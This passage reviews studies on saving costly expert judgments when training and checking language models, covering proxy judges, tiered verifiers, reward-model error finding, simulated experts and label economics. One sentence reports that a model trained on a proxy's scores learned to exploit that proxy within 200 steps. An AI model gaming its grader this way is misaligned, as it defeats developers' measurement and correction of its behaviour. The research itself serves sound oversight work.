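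Ye and Benton trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety. A copy of the model being trained served as the proxy judge. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus, which wrote a detailed assessment of a story or plan and scored it. Training directly on Opus's scores raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. Ye and Benton measured methods that used fewer expert assessments by the share of this gain each achieved.

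One group of methods put the expert's guidance into the proxy's instructions. About 100 new assessments were collected after every 50 training steps, and if the expert's scores had fallen noticeably, training was stopped and the instructions were rewritten. Another group trained the proxy itself to imitate the expert's assessments and updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, whether or not the expert's scores had fallen.

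| Method | Model | Share of the gain | Expert assessments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proxy | Qwen3-8B | 8% | only to decide when to stop |
| Untrained proxy | Haiku 4.5 | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
| New instructions for the proxy | Qwen3-8B | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| New instructions for the proxy | Haiku 4.5 | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Training the proxy | Qwen3-8B | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
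| Training the proxy | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Training the proxy | Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 10 times fewer |

New instructions gave Haiku no advantage over the untrained proxy. Training the proxy worked much better, but it required the expert's written assessments. When Ye and Benton trained the proxy on the expert's scores alone, the language model learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A preference label contains even less information than a score, which is another reason to have experts explain their verdicts.

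They also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert to assess, such as those on which the proxy's grades varied most or differed most from the expert's. This worked no better than choosing at random. They tested this only for choosing the five or ten examples that the instructions can hold, so the result may not apply to larger samples.

Expert checking can take thousands of hours even after large reductions. The rewritten instructions for Qwen3-8B took about 3,000 assessments, 50 times fewer than the standard number, which must therefore have been around 150,000. On that basis, 80% of the gain took 7,500 assessments (20 times fewer) and all of it took 50,000 (three times fewer). At half an hour per assessment, a human expert would need 3,750 hours for 80% of the gain and 25,000 hours for all of it.

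Human experts might also be harder for the proxy to imitate than Opus. Opus's repeated scores for the same story varied by four or five points out of 100, but they all reflected one set of standards. With three psychiatrists, the proxy would have three sets of standards to learn. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for a person.

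### Deciding when to ask

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, consider a developer who must accept or reject a stream of answers using several cheap verifiers and one expensive one. For each answer, their method picks a cheap verifier to score it. The method accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to the expensive verifier. It also sends a small random share of the high- and low-scoring answers, because otherwise it would never detect when a cheap verifier was confidently wrong. It uses the expensive verifier's judgments to learn where to set the thresholds and which cheap verifier to prefer.

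In the experiments, the cheap verifiers were two small language models costing 0.10 and 0.20 per answer, and the expensive one cost 1. The goal was to accept at most 20% of wrong answers and reject at most 20% of right ones. These are the results on a set of mathematics problems:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Expensive checks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper verifier only | 76.6% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 0.37 |
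| Dearer verifier only | 58.5% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 0.34 |
| Choosing between them | 16.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 0.31 |

The combined method met both targets on all four datasets at the lowest cost, but choosing between verifiers may not be the main reason. The method also uses the number of other answers to the same question that agree with the one under review, and learns how much weight to give that agreement. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to several features together.

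If a developer applied such a system to preference labels of which 10% were wrong, and both error rates were at the 20% limit, 2.7% of the accepted labels would be wrong and a fifth of the correct labels would be lost. This calculation holds only if the expensive verifier is always right. In the experiments, that verifier was GPT-4o or a program that checked the answer, and neither could settle a question of taste.

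Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, look for comparisons that would expose a reward model's errors, so that people can label them. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and found that disagreement among them was a moderately good warning sign of error. On the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the models' average prediction was wrong 40.6% of the time, compared with 24.3% overall. Disagreement can't reveal errors that all five models share.

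They then trained two language models to play a game. The first writes an answer on which the five judges should agree. The second sees that answer and writes an alternative meant to make the judges disagree as much as possible. After training, 33.7% of comparisons exceeded a level of disagreement that only 10% had exceeded before. Comparisons that both exceeded this level and exposed an error rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all comparisons.

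But developers have to pay for expert checks, while generating comparisons costs little. Before training, about 44% of the comparisons above the threshold exposed an error. After training, only 29.7% did. Even without any threshold, 34.3% of the untrained models' comparisons exposed an error. An expert limited to 100 checks would therefore have found more errors by checking only the untrained models' high-disagreement comparisons. The game might still expose errors of a different kind, which could be more useful to correct. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the errors improves the judges.

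### Who played the expert

Most of these studies measured expert effort without employing an expert:

| Study | Source of the costly judgment | People in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* | reward model that chose the gold questions | 90 Prolific raters |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | IBM researchers who gave feedback | two groups of paid workers |
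| Xu and colleagues | apparently the datasets' existing human labels | no new raters |
| Shi and colleagues | answer keys, from experts or curated sources | 416 Prolific raters |
| Ye and Benton | Claude Opus | none |
| Hajihashemi and Shen | GPT-4o or a program | none |
| Formenti and colleagues | a language model | none |

Simulating experts lets researchers collect thousands of judgments and repeat training runs, which they couldn't afford to do with doctors or lawyers. It also removes much of what makes expert checking difficult, because a simulated expert doesn't get tired, usually applies one standard, and is correct by definition. The reported savings are therefore in the number of judgments. To convert them into money, a developer has to know what a real expert charges and how often that expert is right.

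### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and can buy labels from non-experts at $1 each, with η = 0.6, or from experts at $10 each, with η = 0.9. Since the number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/η², each label is worth about η² perfectly careful ones:

- 10,000 non-expert labels are worth 10,000 × 0.36 = 3,600 perfect labels.
- 1,000 expert labels are worth 1,000 × 0.81 = 810 perfect labels.

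The non-experts give more than four times as much information for the same money. The experts would have to charge less than $2.25 per label to compete, and even an expert who never lost concentration would be worth only $2.78 per label. These figures are for evenly matched answers. If 80% of careful raters prefer one answer, the totals fall to about 2,650 for the non-experts and 730 for the experts, so the non-experts still give more than three times as much information.

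This comparison assumes that careful non-experts and careful experts would prefer the same answer. Suppose the labels concern a legal question on which 70% of careful non-experts believe something false, while 90% of careful experts know it is false. Only 38% of the non-experts' labels will then favour the right answer (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2), compared with 86% of the experts' labels. With 10,000 non-expert labels, the developer is practically certain to learn the wrong ranking, whereas 1,000 expert labels are more than enough to learn the right one.

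Experts can be the better purchase even when the shared error is much smaller than this. Suppose the developer wants to estimate what share of careful experts would prefer one kind of answer to another, such as legal advice with citations to advice without. If η is known for both groups, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/(2η√n), which is 0.83 percentage points for the non-experts and 1.76 for the experts. The non-experts' estimate also includes any error they share, which more labels don't reduce. The experts' estimate has the smaller average squared error once the shared error exceeds √(1.76² − 0.83²), or about 1.5 points.

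In practice the labels have to answer many such questions, and if the developer divides them equally, there are fewer for each:

| Separate questions | Non-experts' standard error | Experts' standard error | Shared error above which experts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 25 | 4.2 points | 8.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 8.3 points | 17.6 points | 15.5 points |

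Whether to buy expert or non-expert labels therefore depends on how much the model has to learn and how far non-experts are misled. For general questions of tone and clarity, a developer needs to cover many kinds of prompt and can expect non-experts to share few errors, so their cheaper labels are the better choice. For a few technical questions on which fluently written mistakes are common, expert labels may be better despite their higher price, but not if the experts can't agree on what is right.

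A developer can also split the money, spending $9,000 on non-experts and $1,000 on experts. This buys the equivalent of 3,240 + 81 = 3,321 perfect labels, only 8% fewer than spending everything on non-experts. If all 100 expert labels concern the same question, their margin of error is about 11 points, so the developer could detect a large shared error but not a small one. If the labels are spread over twenty questions, five to each, the developer would miss almost any shared error short of a complete reversal. The developer therefore has to decide in advance on which questions non-experts are most likely to share a mistake, and use the expert labels for those.
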